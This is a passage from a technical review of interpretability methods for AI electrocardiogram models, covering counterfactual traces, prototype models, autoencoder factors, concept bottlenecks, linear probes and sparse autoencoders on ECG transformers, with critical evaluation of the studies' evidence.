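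No such comparison is possible for a weak ventricle. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* describes a model that screens patients with left bundle branch block for a weak left ventricle. The researchers generated a series of traces for one representative patient, each with a higher predicted probability than the last. Their text describes taller R waves and shallower S waves (the dips that follow them), but the caption to the same figure lists a longer QRS complex, a longer QT interval and an altered T wave. Counterfactuals are at level 2 on the scale Arends and colleagues proposed, so someone still has to name the change, and here even the researchers described it in two ways.

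### Borrowing from other patients

Instead of generating a trace, software can splice in pieces of real ones. Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025), in *UniCoMTE*, use this procedure:

1. The software finds training ECGs that the model correctly placed in the target class, usually "normal", and picks those most similar to the patient's.
2. It replaces combinations of segments in the patient's ECG, each from one lead and one stretch of time, and runs the model on the result.
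3. It searches for the smallest set of replacements that changes the answer. If random combinations fail, it adds segments one at a time.

Li and colleagues applied this method to a convolutional network that detects six rhythm and conduction disorders. Across 149 ECGs, turning an abnormal result into a normal one required changing an average of 2.93 segments. They argue that this is easier to understand than a Shapley map with thousands of scores. It is shorter, but the number of segments does not show whether they make medical sense.

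Li and colleagues also applied the replacements that corrected one false alarm to other false alarms of the same type. This corrected 43 to 58 percent of them, depending on the diagnosis. They conclude that the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. However, pasting healthy signal into a recording might make it look more normal wherever the segment goes. A comparison with randomly chosen segments would help separate these explanations.

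Spliced segments come from people with different heart rates and anatomy, so they may not fit. Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, reduce this problem by aligning the R peaks of a representative stored ECG with those of the patient. Their altered traces changed the model's answer in 81.3 percent of cases overall, including 98.9 percent for infarction but only 13.2 percent for hypertrophy. The hypertrophy result may be poor because the method also scales the stored ECG to fit the patient's, which could remove the tall waves that indicate the condition. The method altered 78 percent of the signal, so a clinician would have to compare most of the recording to find what mattered.

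A third option is to base counterfactuals on measurements taken from the ECG. *Interpretable ECG Analysis for Myocardial Infarction Detection through Counterfactuals* (2023) extracts features, ranks them and discards the less useful ones before looking for counterfactuals. These counterfactuals are easier to put into clinical terms, but they explain a model that uses those features, not a network that reads the raw trace.

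### How clinicians rated the altered traces

Seven clinicians who specialise in cardiology rated how far each of UniCoMTE's explanations made the diagnostic criteria more apparent, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The mean rating was 3.69, between neutral and helpful. Explanations for right bundle branch block scored highest, at 4.04, and those for sinus bradycardia scored lowest, at 3.11.

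The clinicians did not rate heat maps of the same ECGs, so the score does not show that counterfactuals are better. The paper gives the number of ECGs as 47 in one place and 60 in another, and one of its authors is among the clinicians thanked for completing the questionnaire. Still, most explanation methods get less scrutiny than this. Mozolewski and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology, which found that 43 percent of the studies did not validate their explanations and only 11 percent involved clinical experts.

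For four of the ECGs, more than half of the ratings were "misleading" or "slightly misleading". One altered trace contained flat stretches, probably from a poor recording in the training data. In another, replacements meant to remove left bundle branch block disturbed the PR intervals, so the trace now showed atrioventricular block.

The other two were meant to turn a slow rhythm into a normal one, but the altered traces still ran at about 50 beats per minute. The clinicians reasonably found this misleading. However, the method is designed to stop only when the model's classification changes. If the model did classify these traces as normal, the explanations were faithful and exposed a weakness, because a model that detects slow rhythms should not classify 50 beats per minute as normal. An engineer would want to see these cases, even though they lowered the average rating.

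In interviews that Mozolewski and colleagues cite, clinicians preferred importance scores to counterfactuals because they could read the scores at a glance. They also thought counterfactuals might be irrelevant because these describe hypothetical patients.

### Diagnosis by resemblance

A prototype model compares the patient's ECG with real cases from its training data and bases its answer on the resemblance. Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoECGNet*, developed one for ECGs that can have several diagnoses at once. Two of the same researchers later worked on a successor, which Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) present in *ProtoSSL*. In simplified form, such a model computes

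$$a_k = \text{sim}\big(h(x),\,p_k\big), \qquad P(\text{diagnosis}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k a_k\Big)$$

The network $h$ turns the ECG, or a piece of it, into a list of numbers that represents it internally. Each prototype $p_k$ is a list of the same length, and $a_k$ is its similarity to the patient's list. The last layer multiplies the similarities by fixed weights and adds them up, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability.

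Training moves each prototype towards ECGs with its assigned diagnosis and away from others. The result is a list of numbers that may not match any real patient, so the software replaces it with the representation of the most similar training ECG that has the diagnosis, then trains the last layer. The stored case shown to a clinician is therefore the one the model uses in its calculation. This is an advantage over a heat map, which a separate procedure produces after the model has given its answer.

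Song and colleagues trained a model that follows ProtoECGNet's approach and compared it with ProtoSSL, which learns its prototypes from unlabelled ECGs and assigns them to diagnoses later. The ProtoECGNet-style model reached an average AUROC of 0.900 across the 71 labels in PTB-XL. ProtoSSL reached 0.911 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and 0.881 when they left the pretrained network unchanged. With 14 prototypes per label, either model produces 994 similarity scores, and a clinician would probably see only the largest few.

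Seven final-year medical students then judged explanations from both models for 20 ECGs, without knowing which model had produced them. The cases covered anterior infarction, the two bundle branch blocks and premature ventricular beats:

| Share of favourable judgments | ProtoECGNet-style model | ProtoSSL, network unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The stored case is a good example of the diagnosis | 66.4% | 91.4% |
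| The stored case is a convincing match for the patient's ECG | 67.9% | 82.9% |

The reported p-value for both differences is 0.0156, the smallest the test can produce with seven people, so every student must have favoured ProtoSSL on both questions. The less accurate model had the more convincing prototypes, so a case that helps a network separate diagnoses is evidently not always one that a person would choose as typical.

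About a third of the ProtoECGNet-style explanations failed to convince the students, even though the study included only correct predictions. Explanations for wrong predictions matter more in practice and may be worse. If a model wrongly reports an infarct, a prototype that matches the ECG poorly might warn the clinician, but one that seems to match well might make the mistake more persuasive.

A similarity score also does not show what two ECGs have in common. The network $h$ determines which differences count, and it is as opaque as any other. Two recordings might be close because both have a wide QRS complex or because both contain hum from an ambulance machine. In the second case, the model could match an ECG to a good example of an infarct, and the clinician would naturally assume that the ST segments had produced the match. For a weak ventricle, a stored case confirmed by ultrasound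 would at least be a real example of the disease, but a cardiologist could not easily judge the resemblance without knowing which features to compare.

### A heartbeat as 80 adjustable shapes

Another approach is to describe the ECG with features that people can inspect, then use those features in a simple model. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) did this in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress a signal and rebuild it. They trained it on more than a million ECGs from Boston and two million from Brazil.

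The input was a median beat with 512 voltages in each of the eight independent leads. The first network, the encoder, compressed these 4,096 voltages into 80 informative numbers, called factors, and the second network, the decoder, redrew the beat from them. Training minimised

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta\,\big|D_{\text{KL}} - C\big|$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much information the factors contain about a particular beat, and $C$ is the limit on that amount. The multiplier $\beta$ sets how strictly the limit applies. The researchers raised $C$ gradually from zero, so the model had to capture the most important differences between heartbeats first and could add finer ones later. This encourages each factor to represent a separate kind of variation.

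To find out what a factor represents, a researcher can change it while holding the others fixed and let the decoder redraw the beat. One factor might widen the QRS complex, and another might flatten the T wave. A simple model then adds up the factors:

$$\hat{y} = b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{80} z_{80}$$

If the model predicts age and a patient's value for the QRS factor adds four years to the prediction, a clinician can look at the redrawn beats to see which feature of the beat added them. The weights are the same for every patient, so a wide QRS complex cannot raise the predicted age of one patient and have no effect on another's.

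Patlatzoglou and colleagues also tested a second autoencoder, SCAN, that links the factors to a label in both directions. It can predict age from a heartbeat and also draw how the typical heartbeat changes with age. In its drawings, the PR interval and QRS complex lengthened with age and the QRS complex lost height, which agrees with existing knowledge. SCAN therefore explains the model as a whole as well as single predictions.

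### Where the accuracy goes

Patlatzoglou and colleagues compared these models with ordinary networks on three tasks. All the results come from patients in the Boston collection whom the models had not encountered in training:

| Model and input | Age: average error in years | Sex: AUROC | Death within five years: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, full ten seconds | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
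| Convolutional network, median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Convolutional network, beat redrawn by the autoencoder | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Non-linear network, 80 factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model, 80 factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN, 80 factors | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Reducing a ten-second ECG to one median beat hardly affected the estimates of age and sex, but it lowered the AUROC for mortality by 0.03. A median beat omits heart rate and variation between beats, both of which can be signs of poor health.

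Passing the beat through the autoencoder caused a larger loss of accuracy, about 0.7 years for age. The redrawn beats look nearly identical to the originals, with an average error of 0.006 mV, but the autoencoder discards rare and subtle details that the convolutional network had used. Turning the redrawn beat into 80 factors caused almost no further loss, so the factors keep nearly all the useful information left after compression.

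For age and sex, most of the loss came from the linear step. It raised the age error from 8.38 to 10.04 years, about two-thirds of the gap between the linear model and the ten-second network. An earlier version of the autoencoder, trained only on the Boston data, used 51 factors and had similar errors, 10.07 years with a linear model and 8.52 with a non-linear one. Apparently much of the information about age is in combinations of factors. For example, a long QT interval might indicate something different when the QRS complex is also wide, and a linear model cannot represent that unless a single factor already captures the combination.

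The non-linear network recovers this information, but Patlatzoglou and colleagues point out that it is also a black box, so readable inputs alone do not make a model interpretable.

Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth having. The autoencoder discards details such as faint, high-frequency signals, often from muscle activity, which may predict the label without being a sign of disease. An autoencoder of this kind might well remove the ambulance machines' hum. A model would then score lower at the hospital where the hum helped predict the label, but it might do no worse elsewhere. The study tested all the models on patients from the hospital that supplied their training labels, so we can't tell from its results how much of the gap would remain at another site.

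### A new linear model for every patient

Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-IMN*, offer a linear model with hardly any loss of accuracy. Their convolutional network doesn't predict the diagnosis directly. It reads the ECG and writes a weight for every voltage in it, and a linear model then applies those weights to the same ECG:

$$z = \sum_{c,t} W_{c,t}(x)\,x_{c,t} + b(x)$$

$x_{c,t}$ is the voltage in lead $c$ at time $t$, and a higher $z$ means a higher probability of disease. Each product of weight and voltage is that point's exact contribution to the score, so software can draw a map without a separate attribution method. A penalty on large weights during training tends to make the network rely on fewer points.

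Thambawita and colleagues tested the model on four tasks from PTB-XL, each of which separated normal ECGs from one kind of abnormality. These are the results for signals sampled 100 times per second:

| Normal ECGs compared with | Ordinary convolutional network (AUROC) | ECG-IMN (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduction disorders | 0.9732 | 0.9697 |
| Hypertrophy | 0.9374 | 0.9320 |
| Infarction | 0.9699 | 0.9631 |
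| ST and T-wave changes | 0.9792 | 0.9757 |

The largest difference was 0.007, although it rose to 0.017 at 500 samples per second. Thambawita and colleagues argue that the maps are faithful by design because they come from the equation that produces the answer.

ECG-IMN uses an opaque network to generate new weights for each ECG, which makes it harder to understand than a linear model with fixed weights. When the weights are fixed, a person can learn the rule once and predict what the model will do with the next patient.

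In fact, any model can be written in this form. For a black box with score $f(x)$, set $b$ to zero and choose

$$W(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert x \rVert^{2}}\,x$$

where $\lVert x \rVert^{2}$ is the sum of all the squared voltages. Multiplying each weight by its voltage and adding up the results gives exactly $f(x)$. Nothing about the black box has changed, yet it now has a linear last step and a map of exact contributions. Each contribution would be proportional to the squared voltage, so for every positive score the map would highlight the tallest waves, whatever the model had detected. ECG-IMN learns its weights and need not behave this badly, but the linear equation doesn't prevent it.

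The weights also do not show what would happen if the ECG were different. If one voltage $x_i$ changes slightly, the score changes by

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i} = W_i + \sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial W_j}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial b}{\partial x_i}$$

The map reflects only the first term. The other terms arise because the network changes all the weights, and they could be larger than the first or have the opposite sign.

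A shortcut could go unnoticed in the same way. The network might detect the ambulance machine's hum and assign large weights to the ST segments in response. The map would highlight the ST segments, and every contribution would be arithmetically exact, even though the hum caused the large weights.

A linear last step with weights from an opaque network shows how the final sum was calculated, but not why the network produced those weights. It could still be useful if the weights were stable, for instance if patients with similar ST elevation received similar weights. Thambawita and colleagues provide an online tool that lets users remove a lead or segment and recompute the probability. This would test the explanation if the network computed new weights for the shortened ECG. With the old weights, the result would only repeat what the map already showed. The researchers leave a comparison with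 regions marked by experts to future work.

Part of the autoencoder is also opaque, because a neural network computes its 80 factors. But people can use the decoder to inspect what each factor represents, and the linear weights are the same for everyone. These constraints make it a much stricter model than ECG-IMN and probably explain much of the difference in lost accuracy.

### Models organised by clinical concepts

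A concept bottleneck first predicts named clinical concepts, then uses only those to reach a diagnosis. Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders instead search for concepts inside an existing network. A clinician can check the concepts a bottleneck predicts and, in some versions, correct a wrong one and see whether the diagnosis changes.

A concept bottleneck model needs a source of concepts, but large ECG collections rarely have labels for individual signs. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a concept bottleneck to compare with their own model and used 48 detailed diagnostic codes from PTB-XL as its concepts. This bottleneck model predicted those codes and then combined them into five broad categories. Its predictions could show that "conduction disorder" was based on a more specific diagnosis, such as left bundle branch block, but not how the model recognised the block.

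TRACE needs no concept labels. It compresses the ECG into 32 numbers and divides them into three groups named perfusion (the blood supply to the heart muscle), structure and conduction. Each abnormal category may use only one group: perfusion for infarction and ST changes, structure for hypertrophy, and conduction for conduction disorders. A penalty discourages duplication between the groups.

Jia and colleagues checked the model's connections by setting the perfusion numbers to zero. The AUROC for infarction and ST changes fell to 0.50, and the AUROC for the other abnormal categories did not change. The design guarantees this result, so the test confirms that the software works as intended but not that the perfusion numbers represent perfusion.

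Their other tests suggest that the groups' names describe their contents only loosely. A linear probe could predict ST and T-wave changes from the conduction numbers with an AUROC of 0.87. When the researchers assigned the groups to different diagnoses and retrained the model, the AUROC stayed within 0.0034 of the original. Removing a decoder pathway meant to represent the heart's electrical recovery should mainly have affected the ST segment and T wave, but the energy of the QRS complex changed almost as much (7.3 percent, compared with 7.7 percent).

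Jia and colleagues describe this kind of transparency as a way to audit the model's design rather than explain an individual result. Every prediction of infarction comes from the perfusion group, so a doctor learns nothing about a particular patient from being told this. It may help a developer trace repeated mistakes to one group of numbers.

### Is there a price for interpretability?

The evidence on accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. Jia and colleagues tested their models on PTB-XL and on two other public collections, one from Georgia in the United States and one called CPSC2018. They included ECGFounder, a foundation model pretrained on more than ten million recordings:

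| Model (AUROC) | PTB-XL | Georgia | CPSC2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.909 | 0.811 | 0.868 |
| TRACE | 0.920 | 0.873 | 0.893 |
| Best plain convolutional network | 0.918 | 0.847 | 0.935 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.902 | 0.808 | 0.902 |
| ECGFounder, network unchanged | 0.914 | 0.864 | 0.958 |

TRACE did at least as well as every model without its restrictions on PTB-XL and the Georgia data. On CPSC2018, it trailed the best convolutional network by 0.042 and ECGFounder by 0.064. CPSC2018 has nine labels, and three of them have to share eight numbers in two of TRACE's groups, so the model may have had too little capacity. The concept bottleneck lost less performance on PTB-XL than on the other two datasets.

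The results on PTB-XL and Georgia, and those of ECG-IMN, support computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Older evidence also supports it. Patlatzoglou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by van de Leur and colleagues in which autoencoder factors from a median beat matched a conventional network. However, they also cite it among studies that mostly applied non-linear models to the factors. In their own results, a non-linear network did much better than a linear one, so the two studies may conflict less than they appear to.

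Two differences between the models probably explain most of the disagreement. ECG-IMN and TRACE put few limits on the powerful network that comes before their interpretable part, so their small loss in performance is unsurprising. The linear model on autoencoder factors applies the same rule to every patient and loses much more.

How much accuracy an interpretable model loses also depends on the task. Doctors defined the categories in PTB-XL by signs they can see and name, so a model restricted to those signs can still do well. Nobody has a full list of the ECG signs that reveal a patient's age or risk of death, and Patlatzoglou and colleagues measured a large loss of accuracy on these tasks. Detecting a weak ventricle is more like these tasks than like detecting bundle branch block. Interpretable models may therefore lose the most accuracy on the predictions that clinicians are least able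 to check for themselves, although none of these studies compared a strictly linear model with a black box for detecting a weak ventricle.

### What would carry over to transformers

None of these studies demonstrates its method on an ECG transformer. The networks in the ExECG example, UniCoMTE, the autoencoder study, ECG-IMN and TRACE are all convolutional, and Jia and colleagues included a transformer only as a competing model in their comparison. Jang and Jo leave other architectures to future work, and Thambawita and colleagues suggest that a transformer could replace the network that generates the weights.

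Counterfactuals should be the easiest of these methods to apply to transformers. UniCoMTE needs only a model's outputs, so it could treat a transformer like any other classifier. With CSFM, UniCoMTE could even swap whole tokens. But because CSFM was pretrained on incomplete recordings, it might infer the original signal from the remaining leads and produce the same prediction. UniCoMTE would then have to replace more segments, which would make the explanation longer.

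Prototypes are harder to adapt. Song and colleagues took an existing method that finds prototypes in image transformers by grouping the representations of small patches, and adapted it to ECGs using a pretrained ECG network. It performed poorly, and with small amounts of data it failed. Each token's representation in a transformer also includes information from other tokens, so two T-wave tokens might match because of the QRS complexes before them. A clinician who saw the two T waves side by side would then be comparing the wrong part of the heartbeat.

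## Can a model's internal representation be translated into cardiology?

Researchers can match parts of an ECG transformer's internal representation to clinical findings, but only loosely, and some of the matches change when they repeat the analysis. The main ECG studies here examined transformers directly, so their results don't have to be extrapolated from convolutional networks. Developers and auditors can already use this work to look for problems in a model, but it is not yet reliable enough to explain one patient's result to a clinician.

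### Reading a fact is not the same as using it

The simplest tool is the linear probe. If $h$ is the list of numbers that a model computes for a recording, a probe estimates the probability of a finding as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w \cdot h$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, as in a prototype model. Researchers train only $w$ and $b$ and leave the model unchanged. The probes for right bundle branch block in CSFM were almost perfect, so the model's representation clearly contains information about this condition.

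A probe may be able to read a fact from a model's representation $h$ even if the diagnosis layer does not use that fact. Suppose $h$ contains two numbers, the width of the QRS complex and the patient's sex, and the diagnosis layer gives them weights of 2 and 0. A probe could read the patient's sex perfectly, but changing that number would not change the diagnosis. In real representations, facts are also correlated. Men have slightly wider QRS complexes than women on average, so a probe might read sex partly from the QRS width, which the diagnosis layer uses for good medical reasons. A hospital that can read sex from a model's representation has therefore not shown that the model's diagnoses depend on sex.

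Concept activation vectors, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced, add a test of use. A researcher collects examples that show a concept, such as a long PR interval, along with random examples. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their numbers in one layer. The concept vector $v$ is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them. The researcher then measures how the model's score $f$ for a diagnosis would change if the representation moved slightly in that direction:

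$$S = \nabla_h f(h) \cdot v$$

The final score is the share of examples with the diagnosis that have a positive $S$. A score near 1 means the concept almost always raises the prediction, and a score near 0.5 suggests it has no consistent effect.

When Wagner and colleagues applied this method to ECG networks, they tested separately whether a concept could be read from a network and whether the network used it. They counted a concept as readable only if the classifier was more than 70 percent accurate. They then calculated 100 scores for each combination of model, layer, concept and diagnosis, and counted the concept as used only if those scores were consistent.

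Jang and Jo tested four concepts on their atrial fibrillation network. The concept "atrial fibrillation" scored well above 0.5 in every layer, while abnormal T waves and slow rhythm stayed close to 0.5. The high score is reassuring but not very informative, because atrial fibrillation is the diagnosis the network was trained to make. Testing a concept such as "missing P waves" would be more informative. Both ECG studies used convolutional networks, but *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023) shows that the method also works on a transformer for electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

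The score measures how often a concept raises the prediction but not by how much, so a concept that raises it only slightly in every patient would score 1. If the concept is tested in the last layer before a linear diagnosis layer, $S$ is the same for every patient, so each run can only give a score of 0 or 1.

Probes and concept vectors also require someone to name the concept first. That works for bundle branch block but not for a weak ventricle, which has no agreed ECG signs.

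### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a token

A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of concepts. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each token's numbers as a few active features from a large dictionary:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Take a token from lead V1 that covers the end of a wide QRS complex. After CSFM's sixth layer, $x$ is that token's list of 768 numbers. With the settings that Duan and colleagues used in CADENCE, the calculation runs as follows:

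1. The software subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, a fixed list of 768 numbers that serves as a starting point for every token.
2. It multiplies the result by $W_{\text{enc}}$, which has one row of 768 weights for each of 8,192 features, and adds $b_{\text{enc}}$. This gives 8,192 scores.
3. TopK keeps the 128 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. CADENCE uses a variant that keeps 128 per token on average, so a complicated piece of signal can keep more than a flat one.
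4. Each feature has its own list of 768 numbers in $W_{\text{dec}}$. The software multiplies the lists of the active features by their scores and adds them up, together with $b_{\text{dec}}$. The total, $\hat{x}$, should be close to the original $x$.

Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and uses no diagnoses. A second term in the training objective can make features useful again after they have stopped responding.

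The earlier example, in which three findings shared two numbers, shows why this can help. Finding A was (1, 0), B was (−0.5, 0.87) and C was (−0.5, −0.87). A token with the numbers (−1, 1.74) contains B at twice its normal strength, but someone who reads only the first number cannot tell B from C. An autoencoder with one feature per finding compares the token with all three directions and gets scores of about −1, 2 and −1. It keeps only the highest score, which replaces two ambiguous numbers with one feature that has a clear meaning. Multiplying B by 2 then gives back (−1, 1.74).

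Because only 128 of the 8,192 features can be active at once, it is efficient for each to represent a pattern that occurs often. But the pattern only has to be useful for rebuilding the numbers, so cardiologists may not recognise it.

### What the dictionary contained

Duan and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about nine million tokens from 150,000 ECGs in MIMIC-IV-ECG, a large American hospital collection. It reproduced 96.8 percent of the variation in the original numbers. About 21 percent of the features were dead, meaning they almost never became active. With a larger dictionary of 32,768 features, 70 percent were dead and the reconstruction was hardly better.

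Some features are easy to recognise when the software marks where they are active on the trace. One was active at a single early, wide QRS complex and inactive at the normal beats around it, as a detector of premature ventricular beats should be. Another responded to the sharp pacemaker spike before each QRS complex, and a third responded to the stretch between the P wave and the QRS complex when the PR interval was long.

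The feature that best identified sinus bradycardia was active on the flat baseline between beats. A tenth of a second of baseline looks much the same at 45 beats per minute as at 80, so the feature must depend on timing information that self-attention brought in from other tokens. If the baseline were highlighted, a clinician would see where the transformer stored this information, but the evidence for bradycardia would be elsewhere on the trace.

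To score the features, Duan and colleagues took each feature's highest activation anywhere in a recording and measured how well it separated ECGs with a finding from those without. Across 16 diagnostic findings, the best single feature reached an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best of the original 768 numbers. They also trained probes on all the features together, which reached 0.946, compared with 0.929 for probes on the original numbers. These are some of the individual results:

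| Finding | Best original number | Best feature | Probe on original numbers | Probe on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bundle branch block | 0.797 | 0.969 | 0.980 | 0.988 |
| Long PR interval | 0.857 | 0.944 | 0.957 | 0.962 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.805 | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.946 |
| Inferior infarct | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.896 | 0.943 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 0.631 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.875 |

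For right bundle branch block, one feature does nearly as well as all 768 original numbers. Hypertrophy remains spread over many features, so a clinician would learn little from seeing only the best one.

### Is the comparison fair?

The dictionary offered 8,192 candidates for the best feature, compared with 768 in the original representation, and Duan and colleagues picked each winner on the same test recordings they used to score it. But chance alone cannot explain the gap. If 1,000 of about 15,000 test recordings had a finding, the best of 8,192 features unrelated to it would score about 0.54 by chance, and the best of 768 about 0.53.

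Each feature in the dictionary is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and even randomly chosen directions will sometimes point close to a real finding. This gives a large dictionary another advantage, separate from luck in the test data. A fair test would compare the autoencoder's dictionary with a random one of the same size.

The probes also summarised each recording differently, taking the maximum over all tokens for the features but the mean for the original numbers. A single premature beat might occupy 24 of the 1,200 tokens, so averaging would dilute its signal fifty-fold, while taking the maximum would preserve it. The gains are larger for findings that appear in only some beats or leads, such as premature beats and inferior infarct. For atrial fibrillation, which affects the whole recording, the two probes scored 0.974 and 0.973. The difference in pooling would produce this pattern,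 so it may account for much of the improvement.

The labels are another weakness. Duan and colleagues obtained them by searching for keywords in the ECG machines' automatic reports, so the scores partly measure agreement with software that many clinicians distrust. The researchers therefore applied the same dictionary to PTB-XL, where cardiologists made the diagnoses. The best features averaged 0.825 there, compared with 0.720 for the best original numbers. This is good evidence that the advantage does not come only from the machine labels, but the problem of dictionary size remains.

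They also compared findings by which features were active in each. Atrial fibrillation was similar to atrial flutter, a related rhythm, and left bundle branch block was similar to a wide QRS complex. Cardiologists would agree with both pairings, but bundle branch block involves a wide QRS complex by definition, so many of the same patients are in both groups and some similarity between those two findings is inevitable.

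### What happens when a feature is removed

Good separation shows only that a feature accompanies a finding. To test whether the feature contributes to a prediction, Duan and colleagues reduced its activation step by step to zero, rebuilt the 768 numbers and measured how the prediction changed. They used 80 ECGs with confident positive predictions for each of four targets. The logit, the score that $\sigma$ converts into a probability, fell by 0.62 for left bundle branch block, 0.40 for a wide QRS complex, 0.36 for age and 0.27 for death within a year. Removing a random feature, or one representing atrial fibrillation, changed nothing.

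The drop for bundle branch block is modest. A predicted probability of 95 percent would fall to about 91 percent, so most of the evidence lies in other features.

The test also had little chance of failing. The predictions came from a linear probe that the researchers had trained on the average of the sixth layer's tokens. For such a probe, with weights $w$, removing feature $j$ changes the logit by

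$$-\frac{1}{1200}\sum_{t=1}^{1200} z_{j,t}\,(w \cdot d_j)$$

Here $z_{j,t}$ is the feature's activation at token $t$, and $d_j$ is its vector in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Removing the feature changes the logit by the feature's contribution with the sign reversed. Duan and colleagues chose the feature that contributed most to the logit, so removing it had to lower the logit. They also chose the atrial fibrillation feature because its vector was at right angles to $w$, so removing it could not change the logit.

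The result shows how much of a prediction depends on one feature, but not that the transformer uses the feature in its own calculations, because no transformer layer runs after the edit. A stronger test would change a feature in the third layer, let the remaining layers run and check the output of the diagnosis layer that a hospital would use.

Duan ran a more demanding experiment in ECG-InterpBench, a comparison of six ECG foundation models. Duan adjusted the edits so that changing a few features and changing a few original numbers had the same effect on the prediction of one measurement, such as the PR interval, then recorded how much the predictions of unrelated measurements moved. They moved less when features were edited in all five models that qualified for the test. In CSFM, they moved 0.94 times as much as the intended prediction, compared with 2.13 times when the original numbers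 were edited. Editing features is therefore more precise, but still not precise in the ordinary sense, because it disturbs unrelated predictions nearly as much as the intended one. Only 11 of the 49 measurements could be tested in CSFM, because the others did not respond strongly enough in every training run.

### Names written by a language model

Thousands of features are too many to inspect by hand, so Duan and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, describe them. The model received images of the pieces of ECG where a feature was most active, plus counts of the leads and parts of the heartbeat involved. To check a description, they had the same model use it to predict how active the feature would be on other pieces of ECG. Across 1,000 features, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.65, and the correlation was above 0.3 for 92 percent of the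 features.

These 1,000 came from 2,991 features that passed a filter. The filter removed features that were dead, rarely active or almost always active. It also removed those spread over many leads, because they accounted for almost all the failed descriptions in a pilot. The score therefore applies only to those 2,991 features, a little over a third of the dictionary, which are probably easier to describe than the rest.

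Duan and colleagues write that the language model saw no text from ECG reports, but their published prompt includes report phrases as background. These phrases probably made little difference, because adding the full reports in a separate test raised the median only from 0.665 to 0.670.

The descriptions are about shape and position. One begins, "A small pre-QRS deflection in aVR", which a cardiologist could find on the trace but might not know how to interpret. Two of the paper's three example features have the same short name, "aVR pre-QRS notch", so either the dictionary contains near-duplicates or the names miss whatever distinguishes them. A correlation of 0.65 means a description is a fair guide to where a feature will be active. It doesn't show whether the description is medically correct or useful, which cardiologists would have to judge.

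### Six models and 450 autoencoders

ECG-InterpBench supports a more cautious view. Duan trained 450 sparse autoencoders on six ECG transformers, covering five depths in each model, five dictionary sizes and three random starting points. For each of 49 measurements in PTB-XL, such as heart rate and QRS duration, the software picked the best feature on training recordings and scored it on different patients, so the test data did not influence the choice.

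The average correlation between the best features and their measurements was between 0.27 and 0.35. A correlation of 0.3 means a feature accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in a measurement. But in ECG-JEPA, the strongest model on this test, four of the 49 measurements reached at least 0.6, and heart rate and QRS duration were among the easiest to find.

Duan also compared the autoencoders with random dictionaries of the same size. These are the average correlations for two of the models with a dictionary of 6,144 features:

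| What was used to predict each measurement | CSFM | ECG-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 original numbers | 0.651 | 0.726 |
| All features | 0.536 | 0.645 |
| Best original number | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Best feature | 0.266 | 0.342 |
| Best feature from a random dictionary | 0.190 | 0.290 |

Across the six models, trained features outperformed random ones by 0.034 to 0.088. The autoencoders had therefore learned something about ECGs, but a random direction can achieve much of what a single trained feature does.

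The best original number beat the best feature in all six models, even though there were eight times as many features. This is the opposite of the CADENCE result for the same transformer. The conflict is probably partly due to differences in what the two studies measured. A feature that is zero in most recordings can mark the presence of bundle branch block, but it can't track the PR interval across all patients. ECG-InterpBench also appears to use one list of numbers per recording, so its features would not have benefited from taking the maximum over 1,200 tokens. Features are easier to read than the original numbers for some clinical questions but not for others.

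No model was best at everything:

| Model | Accuracy of reconstruction ($R^2$) | Average correlation of best features | Match between training runs, second dataset (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.985 | 0.272 | 0.323 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.972 | 0.351 | 0.340 |
| CSFM | 0.964 | 0.266 | 0.293 |
| ECG-FM | 0.940 | 0.331 | 0.378 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.936 | 0.331 | 0.366 |
| ST-MEM | 0.916 | 0.314 | 0.348 |

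The autoencoders for HuBERT-ECG reconstructed its internal representation most accurately, but their features were among the worst at tracking measurements. A developer who reports only the reconstruction score could therefore mislead readers about how interpretable a model is.

### A feature that may not be there next time

The most serious problem for clinical use is in the last column of the table, which shows that the features an autoencoder learns vary with its random starting point. Duan repeated the whole analysis on 100,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG and compared autoencoders that differed only in that starting point. Each of the most active features in one autoencoder's dictionary was paired with its closest match in another's. A cosine of 1 means that two features point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average cosines were between 0.29 and 0.38, which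 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees.

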